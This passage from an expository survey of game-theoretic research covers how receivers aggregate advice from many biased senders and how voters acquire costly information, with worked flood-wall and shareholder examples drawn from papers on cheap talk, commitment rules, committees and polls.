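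In such an equilibrium, the senders and the receiver must agree on the best decision after every possible tally. If the tally revealed the state, some tallies would show that the deal was middling, and the senders and the receiver would disagree about what to do.

Suppose, for example, that 45% of deals are good, 10% are middling and 45% are bad. Everyone gains as much from a good deal as they lose from a bad one. A middling deal gains the manager that same amount and costs the shareholders as much. In a very large company's most informative equilibrium, shareholders with unfavourable signals always vote no, and so do almost all of those with favourable signals. On average, about ten people vote yes if the deal is good and four if it is bad, whether the company has ten thousand shareholders or ten million. The manager goes ahead if at least seven vote yes. She rejects 15% of good deals and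 accepts 13% of bad ones, and adding shareholders would not reduce either error.

Large juries under the unanimity rule have a similar problem. The expected number of votes to acquit is only one or two, whatever the jury's size. The law imposes that rule on juries, but Chen's receiver chooses a nearly unanimous rule herself, because so few shareholders vote yes that a handful of yes votes is strong evidence.

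Few real votes are this one-sided. When an advisory vote has substantial support on each side, many voters may simply be reporting their opinions, or they may have different aims, and the model allows for neither possibility. The model is more useful for showing that a large number of voters can fail to correct for bias than for predicting how people will vote.

### The effect of a small chance of disagreement

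Even a tiny chance of disagreement can destroy communication when the conflict over thresholds is moderate. In the flood wall example with 70% signals, one report had to multiply the odds by at least 4. Honest reports could do this because switching from "no" to "yes" removed a reliable negative signal and added a reliable positive one. But suppose the flood risk might be moderate, and that the residents would then want the wall while the mayor would not. By Chen's argument with the roles reversed, almost everyone in a large town must then say "yes" in any informative equilibrium. A "no" still reveals a negative signal, but a "yes" carries almost no information. One report can therefore multiply the odds by only about 2.33, which is less than 4, so no informative equilibrium remains.

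The residents of a large town could tell the mayor almost everything if there were no chance of moderate risk, but with any chance of it, they can tell her nothing once the town is large enough. If the residents' threshold were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the required jump would be only 1.5, and a slight chance of disagreement would do little harm. Chen found that in such cases the receiver's errors shrink towards zero as disagreement becomes less likely.

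This result applies to very large groups. The rarer the disagreement, the larger the group may have to be before communication collapses, so a one-in-a-million disagreement may cause no trouble in a committee of eleven.

Chen found that letting senders give more detailed answers doesn't help. If shareholders could rate a deal out of ten and had signals of several strengths, all except those with the most favourable signal would give the same rating in a large company. This assumes that better signals lead to higher ratings and higher ratings make the manager more willing to buy. Senders also stop benefiting from more colleagues once the group is large enough.

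These results leave open what happens if senders follow different plans. Chen conjectures that in the best such equilibrium, some senders would be honest and others would ignore their signals, with a limit on the number of honest ones. This would resemble the limit on honest answers in opinion polls.

### Advisers who know the state

Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion by constructing an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of senders grows. The senders' biases can be almost as large as the range of states and point in any direction, and two possible messages are enough.

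Both results can be true because the models make different assumptions. Rubanov's equilibrium also survives *replacement noise*, where a random value occasionally replaces what a sender sees. This suggests that the senders otherwise observe the state itself, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of a single expert. Measuring biases against the range of states also fits that model, in which the receiver chooses a point on a scale.

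| | Chen | Rubanov |
|---|---|---|
| What senders observe | Separate, noisy signals | Apparently the state, apart from occasional errors |
| States | A few distinct states, some with disagreement | A range, with biases measured against its size |
| Decision | Yes or no | Apparently a point on a scale |
| Senders' aims | The same for all senders | Biases of differing size and direction |
| Equilibria covered | All those in which senders follow the same plan and higher signals lead to higher messages | One constructed equilibrium |

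The first row probably matters most. Chen's senders misreport because what they infer from being pivotal outweighs their own weak evidence. A sender who already knows the state learns nothing about it from being pivotal, and others who know it can expose her lies.

Suppose thirty engineers all know exactly how much the town should spend, from $0 to $100 million, but each wants a different amount. The mayor divides them into ten teams of three. The first team says whether the right figure is above $50 million, the second says which half of the remaining range contains it, and so on. She believes the majority answer from each team. If everyone else is honest, an engineer who lies is outvoted, so nobody gains by lying alone, however biased they are.

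The ten answers narrow the right figure to a range of about $100,000. Three more engineers would halve that range again, so the error shrinks exponentially as engineers are added. Averaging honest but noisy estimates reduces the error far more slowly.

This scheme would fail under replacement noise. If one member of the last team sometimes misread the state, the team's three reports could occasionally differ, and a single report would then move spending by about $100,000. An engineer who wanted to spend $10 million more would always choose the higher answer. An equilibrium that survives such errors, as Rubanov's does, must give senders a better reason to be honest.

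The same kind of scheme could work for Chen's company. If three shareholders knew exactly how good a deal was, the manager could believe any two who agreed and so learn the truth even about middling deals. The yes-or-no decision and the disagreement states therefore do not by themselves prevent full revelation.

But three advisers who share an interest in lying could agree to lie together, so this scheme is much safer when the advisers are biased in different directions or can't coordinate. It also differs from Condorcet's theorem, which uses large numbers to pool scattered clues. Here each engineer already knows everything the mayor needs to know, and she consults several because she can't simply trust one.

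### Two receivers and separate pieces of evidence

When each adviser holds only one piece of the evidence, adding a second receiver can lead them to report it honestly. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl give the example of two cities, each deciding whether to build a solar power plant. One city manager will build only if the plant is at least 75% likely to be cost-effective, while the other requires a probability of only 25%. The experts who advise them think both cities should build if the probability is at least 50%.

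Suppose three experts each have an independent signal that is correct 60% of the time. If they advised only the cautious manager, they could tell her nothing, by the same argument as for the mayor with 60% signals. She would build only if all three said "yes", so the answer of an expert with a negative signal would matter only if both colleagues had positive ones. In that case the expert would think the plant 60% likely to be worthwhile, and would therefore say "yes".

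Now suppose that both managers see all three votes and that the experts care equally about the two cities. The eager manager refuses to build only if all three say "no". An expert with a negative signal therefore has two cases to consider:

| Colleagues' signals | Chance of this case | What a false "yes" does | Chance that the plant is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 24% | Persuades the cautious manager to build | 60% |
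| Both negative | 28% | Persuades the eager manager to build | 23% |

In the first case, the lie leads to a plant that the expert mildly favours. In the second, more likely case, it leads to one that she strongly opposes. So she tells the truth, and by the same reasoning an expert with a positive signal does too. Both managers therefore learn all three signals.

In Galeotti and colleagues' model, a second audience also encouraged honesty, but a single lie moved both decisions. Here, a false "yes" can affect only one city's decision at a time, and the expert doesn't know which. Her own signal helps her guess, because if it is negative, her colleagues' signals are more likely to be negative too.

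Feddersen and Gradwohl compared this arrangement with a committee whose chair sees all the signals and speaks for everyone. A chair who shares the experts' aims would recommend building whenever at least two of the three signals were positive. Given that recommendation, the plant would be only 65% likely to be worthwhile, so the cautious manager would ignore it. The eager manager would ignore a recommendation not to build. Both managers can therefore learn all three signals from separate votes, but a single chair with the same evidence can't persuade either of them.

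With eleven experts, a majority recommendation would be right 75% of the time, just enough for both managers to follow it. The experts would then prefer to speak through the chair, because both cities would do exactly what the experts wanted. The managers would still prefer to see the separate votes and apply their own standards. Feddersen and Gradwohl conclude that a rule requiring committees to publish their members' votes can help in this situation, because the experts wouldn't choose to publish them. With a single receiver whose aims differ moderately from the experts', publishing the votes can instead destroy the little information that a chair would convey.

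Feddersen and Gradwohl point out that a similar argument works with only one receiver if the experts don't know her threshold. If a manager might be either cautious or eager, an expert can't tell which way a lie will push her. Similarly, the jurors were more honest when they were unsure of one another's thresholds.

It may also help explain Levit and Malenko's surprising finding that an activist investor, who can threaten to replace a company's directors, makes advisory votes more informative only if the activist's interests differ substantially from those of the other shareholders. An activist with different aims may make it risky for shareholders to exaggerate to the manager, while one who shares their aims would not add this risk.

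Two receivers don't always produce honest votes. With the 60% signals above, the experts can care up to about three times as much about one city as about the other and still vote honestly, but beyond that they vote mainly to influence the city they care about more. The votes must also be simultaneous. If the experts speak in turn and the first few say "yes", those who follow know that only the cautious manager still needs persuading, so they have reason to say "yes" whatever their signals. Earlier experts anticipate this, and Feddersen and Gradwohl showed that no persuasive equilibrium exists in this case if the managers' thresholds are far enough from the experts'. Letting the experts share their evidence before voting also removes the benefit, because they can then coordinate their votes as a single adviser would.

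## Fixing in advance how advice will be used

The mayor and the managers in the last section heard the reports and then did whatever looked best. A receiver may learn more if she commits to a rule before hearing the reports, even one she will sometimes regret following. The promise to spend the median answer was one such commitment, and commitments can also help when the decision is yes or no.

### A promise the mayor may regret

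Suppose four inspectors each examine a different stretch of a riverbank. Each stretch is equally likely to be weak or sound, whatever the state of the others. A flood wall brings $10 million of benefits for every weak stretch. The mayor puts its cost at $26 million, so she would build it if she knew that at least three stretches were weak. The inspectors put the cost at $15 million, so they would want it built if at least two were weak.

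If the mayor doesn't fix in advance how she will use the reports, she learns nothing from them. One report can raise her estimate of the benefits by at most $10 million, so it can lead her to build only if the other three already imply benefits of at least $16 million. That is more than the inspectors require to favor building, so every inspector reports a weak stretch, including those who found a sound one.

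Now suppose she promises to build if exactly three inspectors report a weak stretch, but not if all four do. An inspector with a sound stretch who lies about it can change the decision in two ways:

| Other stretches | Chance | Effect of the lie | Value to the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak, one sound | 3/8 | The mayor builds | Gain of $5 million |
| Three weak | 1/8 | The mayor doesn't build | Loss of $15 million |

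The expected gain and loss are equal, so he has no reason to lie. An inspector who found a weak stretch does strictly better by reporting it. The promise is worth $1 million to the mayor on average, compared with about $1.9 million if she could see every stretch herself. But if all four stretches are weak, she has to reject a wall that everyone wants.

The mayor could instead pay her inspectors. A *scoring rule* pays forecasters according to how well their forecasts match what happens, and Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* adapts such rules to experts who have a stake in the decision. In Azrieli's *Monitoring experts* (2019), payments can't depend on the true state, so the decision maker bases them on everybody's reports and the experts in effect monitor each other. The mayor could also verify the reports by sending someone to inspect the riverbank again. Promising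 in advance how she will use the reports requires neither money nor a second inspection, but she can then reward or punish the inspectors only through the decision itself, so the punishment hurts her too.

### Letting experts confer

Wolinsky (2002), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, studied experts like these, who share a bias. In his model, as described in *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025), each expert's evidence is a two-valued signal, independent of the others', which the expert can prove. Wolinsky found that the best rule can have the receiver accept in several separate ranges of evidence and reject in between. More favourable evidence can therefore lead to a worse result for the experts, as it does when all four inspectors report a weak stretch.

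A receiver who can't make such a promise may still gain by letting experts talk in small groups. Suppose the four inspectors can't prove anything but work in pairs. Each pair compares notes, then tells the mayor "no" if both of its stretches are sound and "yes" otherwise. When a pair says "yes", the benefits from its two stretches together average $13.3 million. If both pairs say "yes", the average total is $26.7 million, just enough for the mayor to build.

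A pair with two sound stretches has no reason to lie. Its answer matters only if the other pair says "yes", and the wall's benefits would then average $13.3 million, less than the $15 million the inspectors require. A pair with one weak stretch would expect $23.3 million and honestly says "yes". Conferring works here because a pair's answer can move the mayor's estimate by $13.3 million, which is more than the $11 million gap between her standard and theirs. A single inspector's answer can't move her estimate by $11 million.

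Putting all four in one room would be a mistake, because they would recommend the wall whenever at least two stretches were weak. The average benefit in those cases is $25.5 million, so the mayor would ignore their advice.

| Arrangement | Mayor's average gain |
|---|---|
| Each inspector reports alone, with no promise | Nothing |
| All four confer and speak as one | Nothing |
| Two pairs confer separately | $0.4 million |
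| Each reports alone, and she promises to build on exactly three | $1 million |
| She sees every stretch herself | $1.9 million |

The ranking depends on the size of the bias. If the inspectors put the cost at $21 million, all four together would recommend the wall only when three or more stretches were weak, as the mayor wants. *Divide or Confer* (2025), an earlier draft by the same authors as *Divide and Confer*, found that with few senders and a moderate bias, a receiver can do no better than let the senders confer privately and make a joint recommendation. Moving the decision closer to her own wishes would require punishments that harm her more than the change helped. The draft compares this arrangement to a chief executive who canvasses division managers before presenting a summary to the board.

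### Checking reports against each other

The receiver can't catch an inspector's lie by comparing reports, because the state of one stretch gives no information about the next. When advisers have overlapping information, the receiver can compare their answers. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008), in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, showed that the receiver can then extract the information by distorting her decisions, and that the distortions can be small if the advisers' signals are accurate enough or there are many advisers.

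A simple scheme shows how this can work. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be needed or not, and each of 101 residents has a signal that is correct 70% of the time. The mayor wants to build only if the wall is needed, but the residents want it regardless. Without a promise, they would all say "yes" and she would learn nothing. Instead, she announces the following procedure:

1. Each resident privately tells her whether the wall is needed.
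2. With a probability of 99.6%, she does what the majority says.
3. Otherwise, she picks one resident at random and compares that person's answer with the majority of the other 100, tossing a coin if they are tied.
4. If the answers match, she builds the wall. If they don't, she doesn't.

Suppose the other residents are honest, and one resident has a negative signal. A false "yes" from her changes the majority only if the others split evenly, which happens about 1.3 times in 100,000. But it lowers her chance of matching the others from 70% to 30%, because her signal suggests that most of them will say "no". The mayor picks her only about once in 25,000 times, but this small risk of losing the wall outweighs the even smaller chance of changing the majority.

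With fewer residents, each has more influence on the majority, so the mayor must use the random check more often. She would need it about 16% of the time with 51 residents and 78% of the time with 11, which would defeat the purpose. If signals were 90% accurate, however, using it 2% of the time would be enough with 11 residents.

The scheme assumes that signals are related through the state, so that a resident's own signal helps her predict the other answers. The mayor must also know which decision each resident wants, or she can't tell how to reward them. Finally, the mayor must be willing to build a wall that nearly everyone has told her is unnecessary, since that is the reward for an honest "no".

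Above all, the other residents must be honest. If all 101 say "yes" whatever they have seen, their answers always match and they always get the wall. Always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and the residents prefer it. Gerardi and colleagues report that their mechanisms are immune to manipulation by small groups, but this does not guarantee protection against a whole town with a common interest in lying.

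Payments can reduce the need for distorted decisions. According to Best and colleagues, McLean and Postlewaite (2004) showed that combining cross-checking with payments can achieve the ideal outcome for a group of any size, and that the payments shrink to zero as the group grows.

### When no report can check another

*Divide and Confer*, whose latest draft dates from August 2026, studies what a receiver can achieve when there are very many senders and cross-checking is impossible. The receiver must accept or reject a proposal. The senders share the same bias towards acceptance, and each has an independent signal about one part of the proposal's value. The state is the sum of these signals, scaled so that adding senders divides the same total uncertainty among more people.

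In the paper's example with two senders, each signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The receiver gains the sum of the two signals if she accepts, while the senders gain that sum plus 3, so they always want her to accept. A single sender who saw both signals could tell her nothing. With two senders, the best rule uses these probabilities of acceptance:

| Reports | Probability of acceptance |
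|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 3/7 |
| 1 and 0 | 5/7 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Any pair with a negative sum | 0 |

Under this rule, the receiver always rejects the best possible proposal, yet she still gets 36% of what she would gain from knowing both signals. The rule treats 1 and −1 differently from two zeros, although both pairs sum to zero, because rejecting some proposals after two zeros discourages a sender with a signal of −1 from claiming 0. The best rule that depends only on the sum gives her 33%.

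Best and colleagues proved that, as the number of senders grows, the optimal rule approaches a simpler one in which the receiver accepts if the reported total lies between two cutoffs and rejects otherwise. With many senders, each sender's signal tells him almost nothing about the total or about what the others will say, so the receiver no longer gains from distinguishing between combinations of reports with the same total.

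Suppose a thousand inspectors share the riverbank. The wall's net benefit to the mayor follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The inspectors value the wall at $10 million more than she does. If they got their way, she would build whenever the net benefit was above −$10 million. Under the best rule, she builds if the reported total is between about −$5.1 million and $19.6 million.

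A small exaggeration matters only at one of these cutoffs. At the lower one, it wins the inspectors a wall that they value at $4.9 million. At the upper one, it loses them a wall that they value at $29.6 million, about six times as much, but the total is only about a sixth as likely to be there. The two effects cancel. In general, the cutoffs must satisfy:

likelihood of lower cutoff × senders' gain there = likelihood of upper cutoff × senders' gain there

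If her inspectors are honest, the mayor loses little by rejecting the very best proposals, because they are rare. She turns down a wall worth more than $19.6 million about 2.5% of the time. In return, she avoids one that would cost her between $5.1 million and $10 million about 15% of the time. Exaggeration also shows up most in high totals, so rejecting very high ones deters lying. If inspectors pushed the reported total up by $100,000, totals near $20 million would become about 2% more common, while those near $5 million would become only 0.5% more common.

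How much information survives depends on the bias. The table shows the mayor's average gain with very many inspectors, as a share of what she would gain from knowing the state.

| Inspectors' bias | Inspectors get their way | Best rule with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 88% | 89% |
| $10 million | 61% | 73% |
| $20 million | 14% | 50% |
| $30 million | 1% | 37% |

Commitment helps little when the bias is small and a great deal when it is large, but it can't always help. If the inspectors' bias is $10 million and the mayor also requires a net benefit of more than about $6.2 million to build, her best rule with a large group of inspectors is to ignore them and never build.

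Dividing the work among more inspectors doesn't bring these shares closer to 100%. In most of the earlier models, each new voter adds information, so a tiny fraction of a huge electorate can identify the state. Here, a tiny fraction of the inspectors has seen only a tiny fraction of the riverbank. If each new inspector examined a new stretch as long as the others, the stakes would grow with the number of inspectors, and a fixed $10 million disagreement would rarely affect the decision. Which model fits depends on whether adding members increases the group's total knowledge or only divides the same knowledge among more people.

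Best and colleagues also considered senders with different known biases. The receiver still rejects when all the groups' reports are very favourable, but she gives more weight to the less biased group. The 2025 draft suggests that online platforms may already do something similar, since Amazon's removal of suspected fake reviews resembles a rule that deletes some five-star reviews when there are too many. But a platform that only wanted to remove fake reviews might behave the same way.

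### If she can't keep her word

Suppose the thousand inspectors report a total of $25 million. The mayor promised to reject the wall, but she and every inspector now want to build it, so nobody would hold her to her promise. If the inspectors foresee this, the threat no longer deters them from exaggerating, and the rule fails. The problem would be less serious for a mayor who promised to spend the median answer, because many residents would object if she broke that promise.

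She can avoid the problem if a trusted mediator collects the reports, applies the rule and tells her only "build" or "don't build". In the example with four inspectors, "build" means that exactly three stretches are weak, so the benefits are $30 million. "Don't build" could mean that all four are weak, but it usually means that two or fewer are, and the average benefit is $16.7 million. She therefore follows the advice in both cases, even though she hasn't promised to.

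Best and colleagues proved that this works for the optimal rule whenever the receiver has only two options. If she wanted to disobey one of the recommendations, she would do at least as well by ignoring the mediator, so the rule couldn't have been optimal. With more than two options, this argument can fail. A mediator would also solve the problem in the scheme with 101 residents, because the mayor wouldn't know whether a recommendation came from the majority or the random check, and the recommendation would nearly always be right.

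The mediator must still commit to applying the rule, even when everyone would be happier if he didn't, and to keeping the reports secret from the mayor. The inspectors must also report separately. If they could confer, they would agree to report a total of, say, $10 million whenever they wanted the wall, and the upper cutoff would never deter them. Keeping them apart may be difficult. The 2025 draft cites work by Antic and colleagues in a similar setting, where senders can get their preferred outcome through conversation even while the receiver listens.

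Without a binding promise or a mediator, the mayor can't use the rule with two cutoffs or reward residents for matching their neighbours. She can still let inspectors confer in pairs, because she builds only when their answers persuade her to. She can also let a whole group make a single recommendation if the group's bias is small enough for the recommendation to be worth following.

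## Who pays for information in a large group

The inspectors in the last section had already examined the riverbank, so the mayor only had to get honest reports from them. Often, though, people must first decide whether to gather information at all. A resident who wants to vote sensibly on a flood wall may have to read an engineering report. She alone spends the time and effort to read it, but the whole town shares the benefit of a better decision, so she may *free-ride* and leave the reading to others.

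The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that most voters are rationally ignorant, because a single vote is unlikely to change the outcome. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003, published in 2006), Martinelli found that the electorate can still do better than a coin toss even when each voter learns very little.

### What a little accuracy is worth

Suppose a town votes by simple majority on whether to build a wall that is equally likely to be needed or not, and every resident gains $100 if the decision is right. Without effort, a resident's signal is right half the time, but she can raise its accuracy to 0.5 + x at a cost of C(x).

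Her learning helps only if her vote is pivotal. She therefore keeps learning until the marginal cost of accuracy, C′(x), equals what accuracy is worth to her:

C′(x) = chance of being pivotal × $100

When voters know almost nothing, a single vote decides the outcome about 8% of the time among 101 voters, 2.5% among 1,001 and 0.08% among a million. This chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so voters have less reason to learn as the group grows.

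Martinelli worked through two cost functions, which in this example are 100x² dollars (quadratic) and 100x³ dollars (cubic). Under the quadratic one, going from 50% to 60% accuracy costs $1 and certainty costs $25. A person deciding alone is always pivotal, so she buys certainty under either function. In a group, everyone buys less:

| Voters | Each voter's accuracy (quadratic) | Right decisions (quadratic) | Each voter's accuracy (cubic) | Right decisions (cubic) |
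|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 71% | 79% | 82% | 91% |
| 101 | 53% | 74% | 58% | 95% |
| 1,001 | 51% | 74% | 53% | 98% |
| Limit as the electorate grows | 50% | 74% | 50% | 100% |

With quadratic costs, a million voters do no better than a hundred, and both groups do worse than a single decision maker. The town's total spending on information also levels off at about $10.50, less than half of what the single decision maker spends.

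Each of the 101 voters spends about ten cents on information. If they all spent $1, the majority would be right 98% of the time and each voter would be about $23 better off. But if only one voter spent $1, she would pay an extra 90 cents and herself gain a benefit worth about 44 cents.

### Why the cheapest information matters most

Each voter in a large electorate buys only a tiny amount of information, x, so the result depends on what the first tiny amount costs. The better option's expected lead grows with the number of voters times x, while random variation in the vote grows with the square root of the number of voters. The lead can keep pace with this variation only if x shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of voters, which is also the rate at which a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks.

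With quadratic costs, marginal cost is proportional to x, so x shrinks as fast as that chance. The lead and the random variation then grow at the same rate, and the share of right decisions settles at 74%. With cubic costs, marginal cost is proportional to x squared, so x shrinks more slowly and the electorate becomes almost certain to be right.

If even the first bit of information has a positive marginal cost, learning stops once the group is large enough. Suppose every percentage point of accuracy costs at least five cents. A point is worth $1 to a pivotal voter, so nobody learns once the chance of being pivotal is below 5%, which happens with more than about 255 voters. The town then does no better than a coin toss. Martinelli showed that large electorates also fail this way when the first bit is free but marginal cost then rises too steeply, as it does if the cost is proportional to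 x^1.5.

In the quadratic case, the limit depends on the stakes and on how many voters are open to persuasion. If a right decision were worth $1,000 to each resident instead of $100, a large electorate would be right about 96% of the time. If half the residents were partisans, evenly split between the two sides, it would be right only about 65% of the time.

Martinelli considered low initial costs plausible because people come across political news without looking for it and need only give it a little attention. If they pick up some useful information for free, the cost of learning more stops mattering in a large electorate, and Condorcet's theorem applies. But people who follow the same news may make the same mistakes, and the theorem assumes that voters' mistakes are independent.

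It also helps that his voters are equally good at learning. *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin* (2014) shows that majority elections can fail to aggregate information when voters' skills differ. Improving voters' skills as the population grows or limiting participation to the most competent citizens can partly correct this.

### When one option starts ahead

In Martinelli's main example, voters are undecided before they learn anything. In Heese's *On Political Information and Culture*, one option looks better at the outset, which creates a second, much worse equilibrium.

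Suppose residents start out 75% sure that the wall is needed. If enough of them vote for it without learning more, the wall is ahead whether or not it is needed, and everyone else has little reason to learn. In a large electorate, the wall then almost always passes, even when it isn't needed. If small amounts of information take little enough effort to get, there is also an equilibrium in which people learn enough to get the decision right. In one of Heese's examples, both equilibria exist with only 21 voters.

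In the worse equilibrium, each voter's own information could become more valuable if others learned more, because an unneeded wall would lose some of its lead and the race would be closer. Voters are therefore not simply free-riding. Heese suggests that this may help explain why campaigns to inform voters had limited effects in a meta-analysis by Dunning and colleagues. A campaign can make facts easier to get without changing how much people expect their neighbours to learn. The limited effects could also have simpler causes, such as people ignoring the campaign.

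### Choosing a committee and a voting rule

A town could reduce this free-riding by leaving the decision to a small committee. Its designer must then choose how many members to appoint and how many votes to require. The voting rule affects both whether members gather evidence and how they use it.

Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, modeled a committee of identical members who each choose whether to buy a signal of fixed quality. He found that requiring a large majority, or even unanimity, to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's signal is accurate enough. This holds regardless of the members' preferences and the cost of information.

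Suppose a committee of engineers is deciding whether to build a wall that is equally likely to be needed or not. Each engineer counts building an unneeded wall as a loss of $80 and failing to build a needed one as a loss of $20, so they all want to build only if the wall is at least 80% likely to be needed. The table shows the rule that makes the best use of their signals and how much each engineer's signal adds to the expected result.

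| Engineers | Votes needed (90% signals) | Value of each signal (90% signals) | Votes needed (60% signals) | Value of each signal (60% signals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $2.70 | Never build | Nothing |
| 3 | 2 | $0.90 | Never build | Nothing |
| 4 | 3 | $0.73 | 4 | $0.27 |
| 5 | 3 | $0.24 | 5 | $0.10 |
| 6 | 4 | $0.22 | 5 | $0.33 |

An engineer investigates only if her signal adds at least as much as it costs her. If each signal is 90% accurate and costs $1.50, the best committee has two engineers who must both approve the wall, because three would not all investigate.

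With 60% signals, unanimity makes the best use of the evidence in a committee of four or five. But each signal is worth more in a committee of six, so six engineers would pay any price that four or five would. The committee of six also makes better decisions, and it needs only five votes. A unanimous committee is therefore never the best choice with these weaker signals, whatever their price.

Requiring more votes can also discourage some members from investigating. Zhao (2019), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, considered committees whose members lean towards different options. If a rule makes it harder to approve a wall, members inclined to oppose the wall have less reason to investigate, because the rule already favours their side, and the total amount of information can fall. But Zhao also found that a designer who can choose both the members and the rule does best with a unanimous vote,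 with one of the options as the status quo.

*Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) considers delegating a vote to a committee that decides by majority and may receive payments. The best committee is small in absolute terms if its members can learn the whole truth, and small relative to the population if they can learn only part of it. It should have more than one member in both cases.

### Rules that waste some evidence

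Persico considered only rules that require a fixed number of votes. In *Information Acquisition in Committees*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) let the designer commit to any rule for turning reports into a decision. They found that the designer may do best by deliberately misusing evidence to get members to investigate.

Suppose the engineers' signals are 90% accurate and cost $2 each. Under an ordinary vote, the mayor can get only two engineers to investigate. A third would rather save the $2 and say "no" without investigating, because this makes the expected result only 90 cents worse.

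The mayor instead appoints three engineers and promises to build the wall if all three say "yes", and to build it 83% of the time if exactly two do. If the other two say "yes", an engineer who says "no" without investigating now also risks losing a wall that her "yes" would have guaranteed. This raises her expected loss from not investigating to $2, so she is willing to investigate. Compared with never building, this committee improves the expected result by $8.37, while two engineers under an ordinary vote improve it by $7.70. These figures leave out the engineers' costs because the designer in Gerardi and Yariv's model cares only about the decision.

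With two "yes" reports and one "no", the wall is 90% likely to be needed, so the mayor must again keep a promise she will sometimes regret. Gerardi and Yariv proved that if information is cheap enough and an efficient rule could not get everyone available to investigate, the best rule almost always wastes some evidence. They also noted that beyond a certain number, having more people available doesn't improve the decision.

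The direction of the distortion depends on how members would be tempted to avoid work. In a related model by Li, which Gerardi and Yariv describe, members invest in the accuracy of signals that everyone can see. If uninformed members would prefer to convict, requiring stronger evidence for conviction gives them more reason to look for it.

The designer can do much better if she can see who has investigated. She can promise to follow the evidence if everyone investigated and to decide against it if anyone didn't. A large committee would then investigate and almost always be right, because any member who shirked would almost guarantee a bad decision. But a jury foreman can't easily tell which jurors listened to a witness.

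### Polls that show when to pay attention

Voters in a large election could save effort if they knew when their votes were likely to matter. Gomberg and Hoshino (2025), in *Elections with Opinion Polls*, studied voters who can pay attention both to the issue and to a poll of how others will vote. A voter can examine the issue closely if the poll shows a tight race and ignore it otherwise. Attention costs her λ for each unit by which it reduces her uncertainty, as measured by entropy. If a right decision is worth 1 to each voter, in the equilibrium in which voters learn something:

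chance of a right decision = e^(1/λ) ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ))

This formula doesn't contain the number of voters, so a million voters are exactly as accurate as one. As the electorate grows, each voter learns less, which cancels the gain from having more voters. The accuracy also doesn't depend on the voters' prior beliefs, the number of partisans or the majority required, provided that partisans alone can't settle the vote and the prior isn't too lopsided.

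If λ is one half, small amounts of information cost about the same as in Martinelli's quadratic example. A large electorate is then right 74% of the time without a poll, as before, and 88% of the time with one. A person deciding alone is also right 88% of the time. She bought certainty in Martinelli's example but doesn't here, because the last bits of accuracy are extremely expensive under this cost function.

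Large elections with polls are still close, but the better option usually wins. Gomberg and Hoshino suggest that this could explain why several studies have found that incumbents or better-funded candidates win too many close US House races for narrow winners and losers to be otherwise similar, as researchers often assume. Eggers and colleagues did not find this pattern in many other elections, and noted that close House races tend to have more polls. This fits the model, but well-informed campaigns could produce the same pattern by concentrating their efforts on close races.

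The model also assumes that the poll accurately reflects how people will vote. Respondents might lie for several reasons given in earlier sections, and a voter who distrusts the poll can't use it to decide when to pay attention. Even with an accurate poll, in some equilibria everyone votes the same way and nobody learns anything. Gomberg and Hoshino's proof that polls help large electorates covers only the case where the two options look about equally good beforehand, though they conjecture that the result is more general.

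### When speaking up is costly

People who already have evidence may find it a burden to report. *Information aggregation with costly reporting* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart, 2018) gives the example of residents deciding whether to speak at a local council meeting. The residents all want the right decision, and the council makes the best use of what it hears and of how many people stayed silent.

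Suppose a right decision is worth $100 to each resident and speaking costs $5 in time and effort. In a large town, the council takes silence to mean that the wall isn't needed. It almost never builds an unneeded wall, but it fails to build about 5% of needed ones, even though the residents' evidence would be nearly conclusive if they all shared it.

The 5% comes from the cost of speaking. If the council would miss fewer than 5% of needed walls without a resident's help, she could improve its chance of being right by less than five percentage points. That would be worth less than $5 to her, so she would stay home. Only people with extreme evidence speak, such as someone whose house flooded to the ceiling. The expected number of speakers stays limited however large the town becomes. In a simpler version where every resident knows the truth, about three people speak on average when the wall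 is needed, whether the town has a thousand residents or a million.

In another equilibrium, silence means that the wall *is* needed, and the council errs in the opposite direction. The residents do better if silence means the state that was more likely beforehand.

Osborne and colleagues found that the council can't reduce these errors by committing to a different rule if it must treat everyone alike. If it can single people out, it can choose a moderately sized group of residents and promise to decide against their evidence if any of them stays silent. They all then speak, for much the same reason that Gerardi and Yariv's committee members investigate when the designer can watch them. The council can instead tax silent residents and pay those who speak. In a town of 1,000, the ideal payments would reduce the net cost of speaking from $5 to half a cent.

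These errors arise because speaking costs everyone the same amount. Osborne and colleagues point out that the errors disappear in Krishna and Morgan's model of large elections, where voting costs vary from person to person and can be close to zero. As in Martinelli's model, the outcome depends on whether some information is available at almost no cost.

### What experiments can test

In experiments by Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim and by Elbittar and colleagues, which Gomberg and Hoshino cite, people either buy a signal of fixed quality or don't, much as in Persico's model. This makes free-riding easy to measure. Suppose a correct group decision earns each participant $100, a 70% accurate signal costs $5, and anyone who doesn't buy one votes by tossing a coin. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone buys a signal in a group of three, about two thirds of people do in a group of seven, and nobody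 does in a group of 21.

A design like this can show whether people buy less information as the group grows, but it can't test Martinelli's more hopeful result, which depends on people being able to buy very small amounts.

Experiments on polls address a different part of these theories, whether people respond to their chance of being pivotal. According to Gomberg and Hoshino, Agranov and colleagues found that polling data changed participants' views of how likely their votes were to matter, and so changed their choices. Sinclair and Plott found that voters made fewer errors when they learned from polls what others intended to do.

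Mistaken beliefs about being pivotal could greatly change how often a large electorate is right. Martinelli points out that voters may enjoy believing that their votes count for more than they do, and so learn more than is rational. In his quadratic example, if every voter overestimated her chance of being pivotal tenfold, a large electorate would be right about 96% of the time instead of 74%. If all voters thought their votes could never matter, they would learn nothing, and the electorate would be right half the time.

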